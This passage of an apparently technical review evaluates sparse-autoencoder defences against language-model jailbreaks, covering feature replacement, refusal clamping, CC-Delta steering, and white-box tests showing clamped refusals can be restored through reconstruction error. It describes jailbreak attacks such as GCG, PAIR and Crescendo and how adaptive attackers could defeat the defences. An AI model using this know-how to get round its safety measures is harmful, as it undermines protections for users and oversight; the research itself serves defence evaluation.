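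A comparison in their appendix undercuts this. Random texts had an index of 0.33 with each other, or about 50 shared features out of 100, so suffixes are barely more alike than random texts. In four of the six combinations of attack and model, they were no more alike. The exceptions were both on Llama, where suffixes had an index of 0.37 under GCG and 0.46 under BEAST, against 0.28 for random texts. The data do show that suffixes activate different features from random text, which could help a defender detect suffixes, but not that attacks depend on a small common set of features that an SAE then disrupts.

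### The bottleneck hypothesis

Saiyed and colleagues explain these findings with what they call the representational bottleneck hypothesis. A suffix works by pushing the model's activations towards a state in which it complies. Without a defence, the search for a suffix can use any helpful direction in the residual stream, but an SAE converts every push into a short list of features and back. Many pushes are lost in the conversion, and the rest become less useful. A sparser code leaves the search fewer options, so ASR falls further.

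On this account, the attacker sees correct gradients of the defended model, but they lead to few successful attacks because few are within reach. Saiyed and colleagues reject masked gradients as an explanation, citing the attacker's full gradient access and the BEAST results. They add that suffixes from a longer, 1,500-step GCG search on the undefended models did no better against the defended ones.

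The gradient measurements are consistent with both explanations. A search could stall at a higher loss, with nearly the same gradient at every step, either because good suffixes are rare or because they lie just beyond a threshold that the gradient doesn't reflect. The BEAST results are the best argument against masking, but BEAST was a weak attack here. On the undefended models, its suffixes had a mean ASR of 20.4%, lower than the 30.9% for the same requests without any suffix. A further drop with the defence in place is therefore weak evidence about how many jailbreaks remain.

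### Why overlapping features might make models fragile

The hypothesis would be more convincing if there were an independent reason to think an SAE removes something attackers need. Research on superposition suggests a possible reason, which is that attackers may be able to exploit the overlap between feature directions.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, set out the mechanism. Suppose feature i has the direction vᵢ, with length 1, and the strength aᵢ. The activation is the sum of the aᵢvᵢ. When a later part of the network reads feature j by taking the dot product with vⱼ, it gets

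vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from all the other features, which stays small on ordinary inputs. An attacker can look for inputs that slightly activate many features in a combination that never occurs naturally, so that the small terms add up.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and that the attacker can change feature strengths by a total of 1, measured as the length of the vector of changes. Changing only the target feature raises its reading by 1. Spreading the change optimally across all the features raises the reading by √(1 + 300 × 0.1²) = 2, although each of the other 300 moves by only 0.05. The overlap therefore doubles the attacker's effect on the reading while leaving the input looking almost the same.

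*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks trained to compress and rebuild artificial features became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. Vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper is cautious about applying this result to real models, where adversarial examples have good explanations that don't involve superposition.

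Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small linear networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in an input, after forcing the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They derived the most efficient perturbation for pushing an input from class s to class t:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

Here W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_s and w_t are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. They then ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows gradients in small steps while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The resulting perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features no longer needed to overlap, and none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded.

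The last result is the most persuasive. The match with the formula is less persuasive, because the formula would hold for any linear network of this shape, whether or not its features overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues also attribute the transfer of attacks between networks to similarities in how the networks arrange their features. Networks trained on independent features arranged them differently each time, and attacks carried over from one network to another 5% of the time. When correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement, attacks carried over 98% of the time. In image classifiers trained on small photographs, the interference between class directions correlated with the pattern of successful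 attacks at 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but at only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but isn't necessary.

### Whether an SAE would remove the interference

An SAE initially seems well suited to removing attacks that make small changes to many features. In the invented example, the attacker moves 300 features by 0.05 each, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove all of these changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that real attacks also affect many features. In the last stage of ResNet18, an image classifier, ordinary images activated about 126 SAE features on average, while images altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351. An SAE with a fixed limit of 126 active features would have to drop most of the extra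 ones.

But the encoder receives only the activation h, not a list of the attacker's changes, and it scores each feature with a dot product, much as a later layer does. If the encoder reads the target feature along vⱼ, the interference adds 2 to the target's score, just as it would have added 2 to the later layer's reading. That is above the threshold, so the SAE marks the target feature as active and passes it on, even though it removes the 300 small changes. Training can adjust the encoder's directions to reduce overlap between features that often occur together, but it can't remove all the overlap when there are thousands more features than dimensions.

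Li et al. (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for small changes to a language model's input that would alter the SAE's features. They succeeded in most of their scenarios, and the model's own activations hardly changed. They were studying SAEs as monitoring tools, with the model running as normal. Under SAE replacement, the later layers would receive the altered features directly, so a weakness in the encoder would become a weakness in the model.

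The decoder also limits the benefit. In Stevinson and colleagues' networks, attacks vanished when the layer had enough dimensions to give each class its own. An SAE spreads features out in its code, but the decoder then maps them back into the original residual stream. On Gemma-2-9B, that puts about 16,000 feature directions in 3,584 dimensions, so the later layers, whose weights are unchanged, still receive overlapping features.

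For Stevinson and colleagues, a bottleneck is a layer with few dimensions, and a tighter one increases interference and makes the network easier to attack. An SAE instead limits how many features can be active at once. Their theory makes no prediction about this kind of restriction, which could have the opposite effect.

### Robustness and cleaner features

A second argument is that robustness and interpretable features have appeared together in some studies. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary features with monosemantic ones, which each respond to one kind of thing. They trained a simple classifier on the features of a frozen image model, after giving 90% of the training images random labels. Accuracy on a 100-class dataset was 34.4% with ordinary features and 45.9% with SAE features. The SAE features were also more robust to random noise in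 the test images.

These gains are real, but they were measured against random noise, which seldom points in the direction that does the most damage. An attacker searches for that direction. Zhang and colleagues also trained their classifier on the SAE's latent code, so it could learn to use the cleaner features. When an SAE is inserted into a language model, nobody has retrained the later layers to do the same.

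Gorton and Lewis studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs that an attacker has altered. In small networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, it reduced superposition. Raising or lowering superposition in these networks also changed how vulnerable they were, so superposition and robustness affect each other, at least at that scale. They then trained SAEs on versions of ResNet18 with different degrees of robustness. At the same sparsity, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust versions better, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't test whether changing superposition changes robustness in ResNet18, because they know of no way to change superposition in a real model without changing anything else.

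Elimadi (2026) argues in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that adversarially trained networks stop representing features that an attacker can easily overturn, and that representing fewer features requires less overlap between them. To test this, Elimadi built artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. But the set-up made this result likely. The weak features never exceeded 0.2, while the attacker's budget was, by a rough calculation, about 1 at the sparser settings. The attacker could therefore erase any weak feature completely, so keeping it would have helped the network little.

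In the other paper, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) continued training two copies of the language model GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a billion tokens. One was trained normally and the other adversarially, with attacks on the vectors that represent the input tokens. These attacks raised the normal copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36. An SAE trained on the robust copy had a 2.65% lower reconstruction error than one trained on the normal copy. The robust copy also had 26% fewer active SAE features on a task of identifying who received something in a sentence.

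The association isn't universal. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted the features in image classifiers in a way that gives less weight to rarely used ones. They computed each SAE feature's share p of the total activation and took

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4, and if one of them dominates, F falls towards 1. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by dividing F by the number of neurons. Adversarial training cut the number of features by up to 60% on ten-class problems, but on two-class problems it could double the number while still making the network more robust. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. They conclude that the simple theory, in which superposition causes vulnerability and robust training must reduce superposition, is wrong as it stands.

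Even if robust training always produced cleaner features, it wouldn't follow that adding an SAE makes an unchanged model robust. In all the adversarial training studies, the robustness came from changes to the weights, and the SAE was used only for measurement. Elimadi used SAEs to count active features in GPT-2, which didn't change the model's output or make the robust copy any more robust. Saiyed and colleagues instead leave the weights unchanged and insert the SAE into the model's computation.

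The two sets of results relate robustness to reconstruction error in opposite ways. Across models at the same sparsity, lower error goes with greater robustness. Across SAEs for a single model, Saiyed and colleagues find the strongest protection against transferred suffixes with the sparsest codes, which generally have the highest error. These findings are compatible, but the first can't explain the second. If anything, the second suggests that the protection may come from the information the SAE loses rather than the features it keeps. One way to test this would be to replace the SAE with random noise that distorts the activations by the same amount, and to optimise new attacks against both versions.

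## The case that adjusting selected features gives useful protection

SAE replacement alters everything that later layers receive. Feature adjustment changes only the features that seem to affect refusal and leaves most of the activation alone. Its supporters claim that making a model harder to jailbreak this way takes few resources, and that developers can choose how much usefulness to give up in return.

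### Amplifying refusal in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after layer six of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training. To find refusal features, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped each feature at 12 while the model answered a sample of 250 prompts. Clamping feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%.

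The main tests used this one feature, with the reconstruction error added back.

| Test | No clamp | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe single prompts refused (WildGuard test set) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| ASR of Crescendo | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| ASR of PAIR | 91.4% | 41.1% | 10.0% |

Crescendo is a multi-turn attack. A second model, here GPT-4o, starts with harmless questions and works towards the harmful request over at most ten turns, backtracking when the target refuses. O'Brien and colleagues ran 90 to 110 such conversations on each of five topics.

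These are large gains from a feature the researchers found with a single prompt. But a system prompt telling the model to be responsible and to keep refusing repeated requests did slightly better against Crescendo, with an average attack success rate of 29.4%. The stronger clamp also nearly halved the model's score on a general knowledge test.

An appendix reports a gentler version that clamps two features at values between 4 and 6. Clamping them at 6 cut GCG's ASR from 53.8% to 3.3%. O'Brien and colleagues call this attack "direct" because GCG had access to Phi-3 Mini's gradients, but they switched steering off while GCG built the suffixes, so in this report's terms it was a transfer attack. PAIR, which rewrites its prompts in response to the target's replies, still had an ASR of 82.0% with feature 22373 clamped at 6. The two tests used different features, requests and judges, so the figures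 aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large to treat the GCG result as typical.

Models other than Phi-3 Mini also have refusal features. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that intervening on certain features changed refusal in two open chat models.

### How CC-Delta chooses its features

In Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), Assogba and colleagues look for features that change during a jailbreak instead of features that are active during a refusal. The method needs pairs of prompts but no model answers. Each pair consists of a plain harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak wrapper, which is a template that surrounds the request without changing its words.

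1. **Compare the same tokens.** Run both prompts through the model and encode the activations with the SAE. Keep only the tokens of the harmful request, which appear in both prompts, and average each feature over them. Subtract the wrapped average from the plain one.
2. **Drop features that nearly always change.** If a feature's difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs, discard it, because it probably reflects the format of the templates.
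3. **Test each remaining feature.** The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ignores pairs with no change, ranks the others by the size of the change, and checks whether the increases or the decreases have the higher ranks overall.
4. **Control false discoveries.** An SAE with 131,000 features could produce about 6,500 false positives at the usual 5% level. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/M, and accepts the first k. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted features at about 5%.
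5. **Rank the survivors.** Each feature's score is the absolute median of its differences divided by their standard deviation.
6. **Steer.** Take the top n features and shift each by its average difference, multiplied by a strength α.

Features that change consistently across pairs rank higher. In an invented example, feature A's differences across five pairs are 0, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and feature B's are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 20. B has the larger average, 4.6 against 1.8, but A scores about 2 and B about 0.1 because most of B's average comes from one pair. Because the score uses the median, a feature also scores zero if it stays the same in more than half the pairs. Together with step 2, this means that every feature with a positive score changes in roughly 50% to 95% of pairs.

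Each difference is a feature's value in the plain request minus its value in the wrapped one, so steering moves the features back towards their values in the plain request, which the model is more likely to refuse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the wrappers lowered all of the top 25 features, and 19 of them were never active inside a wrapper in the training data, so steering here mostly restores what the wrappers suppressed. The effect resembles O'Brien and colleagues' amplification of refusal, although the two teams chose their features differently.

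The chosen features are hard to interpret. The automatic description of the top one mentions freedom of speech, which seems relevant, but others mention musicians, health-conscious drinks and Java classes. Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored these descriptions when selecting features, so the case for CC-Delta doesn't depend on understanding what its features represent.

### Results on twelve template attacks

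Assogba and colleagues applied twelve known jailbreaks to each of 808 harmful requests, using half the requests for training and half for testing. Six of the jailbreaks were wrappers and six were rewriters, which rephrase or disguise the request, for example as an appeal to authority. They trained CC-Delta on only five of the wrappers, using 2,020 pairs, so seven of the twelve jailbreaks were new at test time.

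The researchers scored safety as 100 minus the average harmfulness of the answers, as rated by two automatic graders. Unlike ASR, this score gives partial weight to partly harmful answers. Utility is the average of three scores: MMLU, which tests knowledge; IFEval, which tests instruction following; and the fluency of the model's answers to harmful requests.

The closest comparison is Contrastive Activation Addition ("dense steering" in the table below), which also adds an average difference to the activations but computes it without an SAE. For both steering methods, the table shows results at the safest setting at which none of the three utility scores fell by more than 10 points. Each cell gives safety, then utility.

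| Defence | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 74.2 | 56.2 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 84.2 | 53.3 / 84.7 |
| CC-Delta | 63.3 / 70.7 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 70.4 / 79.5 |
| Dense steering | 60.4 / 70.5 | 70.1 / 80.7 | 67.4 / 84.2 | 57.3 / 80.8 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 60.1 / 74.8 | 63.8 / 84.2 | 77.3 / 84.2 | 64.1 / 85.1 |
| Circuit Breakers | 83.2 / 34.6 | 87.4 / 36.8 | 74.3 / 84.4 | 86.2 / 50.7 |
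| Latent adversarial training | 91.3 / 65.5 | 99.3 / 60.8 | 99.8 / 35.9 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

CC-Delta raised safety by about 12 points on average, twice as much as dense steering. Its advantage over dense steering was large on Qwen but close to zero on Gemma-2-9B. Linear-AcT, a second dense method that adjusts activations throughout the model, scored 68.8 for safety on Qwen, close to CC-Delta. Assogba and colleagues also report that CC-Delta did better than both dense methods on the seven unseen attacks, which is the best evidence that it picks up something more general than the wording of the five training templates.

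CC-Delta compares less favourably with the other defences. On Llama, a short reminder to behave responsibly improved safety more than CC-Delta did, without reducing utility. On Qwen, latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model to behave safely while an attacker disturbs its activations, beat this setting of CC-Delta on both safety and utility.

Circuit Breakers fine-tunes a model so that its internal representations of harmful content break down, and the model often produces nonsense instead of a harmful answer. Because the fluency score covers answers to harmful requests, Circuit Breakers scores poorly when it works as intended. On Qwen, fluency fell to 1.9, but IFEval fell by only 3.2 points and MMLU by 1.1. A developer who doesn't mind nonsense in reply to a harmful request might well prefer Circuit Breakers to CC-Delta, which lost 7.4 points on IFEval and improved safety much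 less.

CC-Delta's main advantage over these methods is that a developer can adjust it without retraining. When the loss of utility was not limited, its safety score reached about 99 on all four models, but the average utility score fell to between 22 and 37.

### Why the choice of features matters

CC-Delta's advantage over dense steering must come from its choice of vector. Assogba and colleagues removed parts of the selection method one at a time on Llama to test which were responsible.

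- When they averaged over the whole prompt instead of the matched tokens, the trade-off between safety and utility got worse, with large falls in MMLU.
- When they kept the matched tokens but ranked features only by average difference, it also got much worse.
- When they removed both parts, safety was high but fluency and MMLU collapsed.
- When they used the matched tokens to build a dense vector without an SAE, stronger steering no longer improved safety.

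The last result is the most informative because token matching helps only when the SAE separates the features. This supports the view that SAEs help find a good direction, even though the running model doesn't need them once the direction is found. But the researchers chose Llama for these tests because CC-Delta's lead over dense steering was greatest there. Repeating the tests on Gemma-2-9B, where the two methods nearly tied, would show whether the explanation holds more widely.

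The number of features matters too. Assogba and colleagues varied the number and the steering strength together, and found that strong protection often needed tens to hundreds of features. They suggest that SAE steering did poorly in earlier studies, including the one by O'Brien and colleagues, partly because those studies used only a handful. O'Brien and colleagues' data partly fit this explanation. Clamping one feature at 12 badly damaged Phi-3 Mini, while clamping two at 4 lowered its MMLU score by only three points and cut the ASR of ready-made GCG suffixes to 13%. Clamping both at 12 did even more damage than clamping one, so adding features helps only if the strength is reduced.

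A related defence gives stronger support. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs whose feature directions give similar weights to neurons that tend to be active together. They scored the defence by the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. On their validation prompts, the score was 55.4 points with a single direction and 90.1 with the full set of about 5,200 directions across four layers.

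The SAE's sparsity seems to matter much less. Assogba and colleagues tried 13 SAEs with different L0 values at the same layer and found no consistent link between the results of steering and either sparsity or reconstruction quality. Saiyed and colleagues, however, found that with SAE replacement, sparser codes stopped more transferred suffixes. The two findings are compatible because steering doesn't replace the model's activations with a reconstruction from the sparse code.

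### PAIR against the steered models

Template attacks are the same for every model, so Assogba and colleagues ran a stronger test with PAIR, which they describe as an adaptive attack. It cut the undefended models' safety scores to around 20. The table gives safety scores under PAIR when utility losses stay within 10 or 25 points. The last column is for OpenAI's Moderation API, an external classifier that screens the undefended model's replies.

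| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10 | Dense, 10 | CC-Delta, 25 | Dense, 25 | Reply filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 | 21.8 | 34.1 | 22.4 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3 | 32.0 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 18.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 62.9 | 27.5 | 41.3 |

CC-Delta beats dense steering on every model at both limits, but some of its lead may come from the settings the researchers tried. CC-Delta lets them adjust both the number of features and the strength, while dense steering lets them adjust only the strength. On Llama, the same dense setting was best at both limits, which may mean they tested few strengths in between.

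The absolute scores matter more to anyone considering the defence. With losses held to 10 points, CC-Delta's average safety score was only 31, and the reply filter did better on all four models. Assogba and colleagues assign the filter no loss because it leaves the model unchanged, but this ignores any harmless replies it blocks. CC-Delta overtakes the filter on three of the four models if the developer accepts losses of up to 25 points, and it can score much higher than the filter with larger losses. Most of its protection against PAIR therefore comes with large losses.

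### How far PAIR tests adaptation

PAIR responds to each refusal, so unlike a fixed list of jailbreaks, it can search for a way around the steering. It's also a realistic test for a hosted chatbot, and *Steering Externalities* (2026) uses it as one to study whether steering for harmless purposes makes models easier to jailbreak.

Assogba and colleagues don't specify whether they ran PAIR against the steered model at every setting. If they reused prompts that PAIR had found on the undefended model, this was a transfer attack, and the results are weaker evidence about how the defence handles adaptive attacks.

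Even in the better case, PAIR is a generic attack, and Assogba and colleagues allowed it only up to twenty queries, whereas Chao and colleagues normally ran 30 separate conversations of three steps each. PAIR also relies on role-play, which appears in CC-Delta's training wrappers, and on appeals to authority and logic, which appear among the rewriters in CC-Delta's test set. PAIR may therefore not differ much from the static attacks.

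PAIR also works without access to gradients or the steering vector. An attacker with both could easily run GCG directly on the steered model, because steering doesn't interfere with gradients. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Assogba and colleagues report such a test.

Tests of two related defences suggest that adapting the attack would make a difference. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) presents a defence that uses no SAE and learns to correct activations resembling a jailbreak. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the GCG attack succeeded in 7.1% of attempts when it did not account for the steering, 12.6% when it optimised against the steered model, and 15.5% when it also searched for suffixes that would be hard for the defence to correct.

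Yeon and colleagues ran a similar test of their SAE defence, which uses a classifier to decide when to steer instead of applying a constant vector. The defended model refused 86.9% of harmful requests with GCG suffixes built on the base model. Refusals fell to 71.2% under an attack tailored to the model but without access to the steering, and to 51.9% when the attacker knew the steering directions, their weights and the classifier's thresholds. Dense steering did worse, refusing 31.2% under its own white-box test. But the share of requests that the SAE-defended model failed to refuse rose nearly fourfold between the first attack and the last, and Yeon and colleagues limit their claim of robustness mainly to settings where the attacker can't see the steering module.

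### The argument for a defence that is good enough

Supporters can accept all this and still think the defence worthwhile. O'Brien and colleagues consider it practically impossible to stop every attack, and they see steering as an efficient way to control a model without retraining it. CC-Delta needs almost no extra computation at run time once someone has computed the vector. It generalises from five templates to unseen attacks, and a company could strengthen it during a wave of abuse and weaken it afterwards. For a hosted model whose users see only text, black-box results are closer to the real threat than white-box ones.

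This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the steering vector staying secret, or on a leak doing little to weaken the defence. CC-Delta uses public SAEs and public sets of harmful requests. If the model's weights are also public, an attacker could follow the published method to build a similar vector, then optimise prompts against their own copy of the defended model. *CounterSteer* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, includes this attacker in its test plan, along with a weaker one who can only send queries and a stronger one who has the exact vector. A company that keeps both its model and its SAE private would be harder to attack this way.

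The other difficulty is that simple alternatives already exist. When the loss of utility was small, a moderation filter protected better than CC-Delta against PAIR, and on Llama a prompt reminder protected better against the template attacks. Assogba and colleagues regard external filters and CC-Delta as complementary, which is plausible because they act at different points. But they tested the two separately, so their results don't show how much steering would add to an existing filter.

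## The case that controlling features does not control behaviour

Researchers who steer or clamp features usually start by observing that the model refuses more when they change certain features. Cui and colleagues argue that this shows only that the features are a causal handle, meaning that changing them changes the behaviour. A defence needs them to be a complete bottleneck, meaning that nothing else can bring the original behaviour back while the defender holds them in place.

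Their test starts from cases where a clamp works, so that the model shows some behaviour without the clamp and stops showing it with the clamp on. A tester then looks for a change δ to the clamped activation h_def that restores the behaviour, subject to two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and E_S(h_def + δ) ≈ c_S

E_S computes the values of the clamped features, and c_S lists the values the defender fixed them at. The first condition keeps the change small, and the second stops the tester from undoing the clamp. The clamp stays on throughout, and the tester can't alter the model's weights or choose other features to clamp. A single successful δ shows that the features are not a bottleneck for that input. A failed search is much weaker evidence that they are a bottleneck, since a better search might succeed.

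### The behaviour came back in all four settings

| Setting | What the clamp suppressed | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Probe targets | A classifier's detection of a category from the activations | 74.9% on average |
| WMDP-Bio | Correct answers about hazardous biology | 90 of 91 |
| Indirect object | The right choice between two names | 37 of 37 |
| Refusal, AdvBench | Answers that don't refuse a harmful request | 23 of 24 |
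| Refusal, HarmBench | The same | 43 of 43 |

The probe test provides the weakest evidence about behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, and here it detected categories in biographies and product reviews. Because the tester edits activations, raising the probe's score again is fairly direct. The recovery rate was 81.9% without the requirement that the clamped features stay in place, so that requirement made only a modest difference.

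WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge. Cui and colleagues asked the model each question with its four answers in all 24 possible orders, and kept only the questions that the unclamped model answered correctly in every order. The clamp made the model choose wrongly in 91 cases. Each case is one ordering of a question, so a single question can supply up to 24 cases, and 90 out of 91 is weaker evidence than 90 separate questions would be.

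The indirect-object task uses GPT-2 Small and sentences like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", where the right continuation is Anna. Cui and colleagues clamped features that favour the right name until the model favoured the wrong one. Small changes to the activations made the model favour the right name again in all 37 cases.

The last two results would be more convincing with a control that tested whether an equally small change could also push the model to a wrong answer it had never given. If it could, recovery would show that someone who edits activations can get a model to choose almost anything, rather than that the suppressed knowledge survived the clamp. The size of the changes gives some reassurance. In a small test on six WMDP-Bio cases, the lowest non-zero limit on δ restored none of the answers, 2.5 times that limit restored four, and five times that limit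 restored all six. In the HarmBench refusal test, the changes were about 5% of the size of the activations.

### Getting past the refusal is easier than getting the answer back

The refusal setting is the closest to a jailbreak. Cui and colleagues clamped refusal features in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and tried 520 harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench set. The clamped model refused 203 of them, but only 24 qualified for the test, which required the unclamped model to answer without a refusal or safety warning. On HarmBench, 43 of 159 requests qualified.

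The high recovery rates in the table include any answer that doesn't open with a refusal or a safety warning, even if it is gibberish. Cui and colleagues therefore also counted answers that resembled the unclamped model's original one, and found 15 of 24 on AdvBench and 19 of 43 on HarmBench. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (43–79% and 30–59%). Under a stricter version of the same measure, the counts fell to 12 and 14.

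The true share of harmful answers probably lies between the two measures, because an answer can be harmful without resembling the original. There is good reason to distrust the higher figure. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) removed refusal features from several open models and found that strong interventions often produced incoherent text that a safety classifier still labelled unsafe. The problem was worst in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, where a second judge did not confirm most of the apparent jailbreaks. An automatic check of the openings of Cui and colleagues' 24 recovered AdvBench answers classed 19 as non-refusals, four as partial refusals and one as a full refusal or broken text. Cui and colleagues had not yet completed human labelling.

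Cui and colleagues tested whether the defender had clamped too few features by clamping more of them at one layer. For each clamp, they selected the requests on which that clamp had worked.

| Features clamped | No refusal | Resembles the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| 10 | 36 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
| 20 | 42 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| 30 | 58 of 59 | 28 of 59 |
| 61 | 64 of 64 | 8 of 64 |

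Clamping more features didn't stop the tester from removing refusals, but it did make the original answers much harder to restore. Cui and colleagues attribute the low recovery in the bottom row to damage rather than a successful defence, because clamps on 30 or more features often made the model's output degenerate. With clamps on up to 20 features, which were more stable, at least two-thirds of the original answers came back.

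### Recovery runs through the reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues split each successful change on AdvBench into parts and applied the parts one at a time, with the clamp still on, to find out how the behaviour returned.

| Part of the change applied | No refusal |
|---|---|
| The whole change | 23 of 24 |
| Only the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct | 23 of 24 |
| Only changes to features outside the clamp | 2 of 24 |
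| Only changes to the clamped features | 0 of 24 |

The clamp formula adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation, and the tester's changes worked almost entirely through that error. The unclamped features contributed little. When Cui and colleagues removed the largest changes to those features and kept everything else, the model still didn't refuse in 21 of the 24 cases.

Much of each change fell in the reconstruction error, which isn't surprising, since an SAE responds to only a few directions at a time. More importantly, this part was enough to change the model's behaviour. Cui and colleagues infer that information sufficient for the behaviour remains in the error after clamping. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the clamped model already had the original error and still refused until the tester added something to that error. The experiment therefore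 shows that changes to the error can get around clamping, but not that the model was already using the error to carry the harmful answer.

Other work also suggests that SAE error is more than noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of the error vector, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. Leaving out either the predictable or the unpredictable part made the model worse at predicting text. Larger SAEs may not solve the problem, because at the middle layers studied, the part of the activation that neither the SAE nor a linear function could explain stayed roughly constant as SAEs grew at fixed sparsity.

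### Backup features

The model can also produce the same behaviour through other features despite an intervention. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of features whose suppression made Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B answer harmful requests. Many of the features they found (77 of 110 on Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 on Gemma) were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers stopped suppressing these inactive features, Llama answered about 43% of requests instead of 70%, and Gemma about 12% instead of 33%.

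They attribute this to refusal features that stay dormant until an intervention suppresses others, and then take over. This redundancy helps safety by making refusal harder to remove, but it also means that a list of the features active during a behaviour can omit others that would sustain it under attack. If harmful compliance has similar backups, a defender who switches off only the active features would miss them. Cui and colleagues found little sign of such backups, since unclamped features restored almost nothing in their test. However, their search could more easily use the reconstruction error instead.

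Some features may not be good means of controlling behaviour. Luo and colleagues found no single feature whose removal stopped refusal. O'Brien and colleagues made Phi-3 Mini refuse far more by amplifying one feature. These findings are compatible because amplifying a feature can force a refusal even if the model can refuse without it.

How an SAE is trained also matters. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted features that respond to just one word and measured how far that word fell in the model's ranking of likely next tokens. With the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its old rank 96–98% of the time. With two other families, deletion had more lasting effects. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one SAE will hold for another, even on the same model. Saiyed and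 colleagues also found that two SAE releases for the same layer of Llama gave very different protection against transferred suffixes.

### A user can only type text

Cui and colleagues describe their method as a white-box diagnostic and warn against reading it as a usable jailbreak. The tester changes the activations directly, but a user can change them only through a prompt, and there may be no prompt that produces the required activations. The refusal experiments also used the unclamped model's answer as the target, and an attacker who already had that answer wouldn't need a jailbreak.

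In a comparison closer to what a user does, Cui and colleagues also appended optimised vectors to the input, where the model would normally receive the vectors for extra words. This also removed refusals, but it moved the clamped features much further. That movement makes the method a weaker test of whether the features are a bottleneck, but it wouldn't matter to a real attacker. However, the vectors need not match any actual words, so a user might not be able to produce them by typing.

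SAE defences look stronger in tests with real text. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports some evidence that adversarial suffixes don't easily defeat a clamp on biology features, but states that this proves little. The same attack also failed against RMU, an unlearning method that changes the model's weights, even though earlier work had shown that attackers with enough computing power can defeat established unlearning methods. The attack was therefore probably too weak to test either method properly.

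*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) presents a defence that uses an SAE to detect when a model is about to reveal knowledge it should withhold. Asking the same question up to 64 times recovered 0.25% of that knowledge from a DeepSeek model and none from a Gemma model. This is useful evidence about ordinary users, who might ask again, but repeated sampling doesn't target the defence's weak points. The paper also traces several false alarms to features that responded to the style of an answer's opening instead of the knowledge itself. An attacker might exploit this by getting the model to give the same information in a different style.

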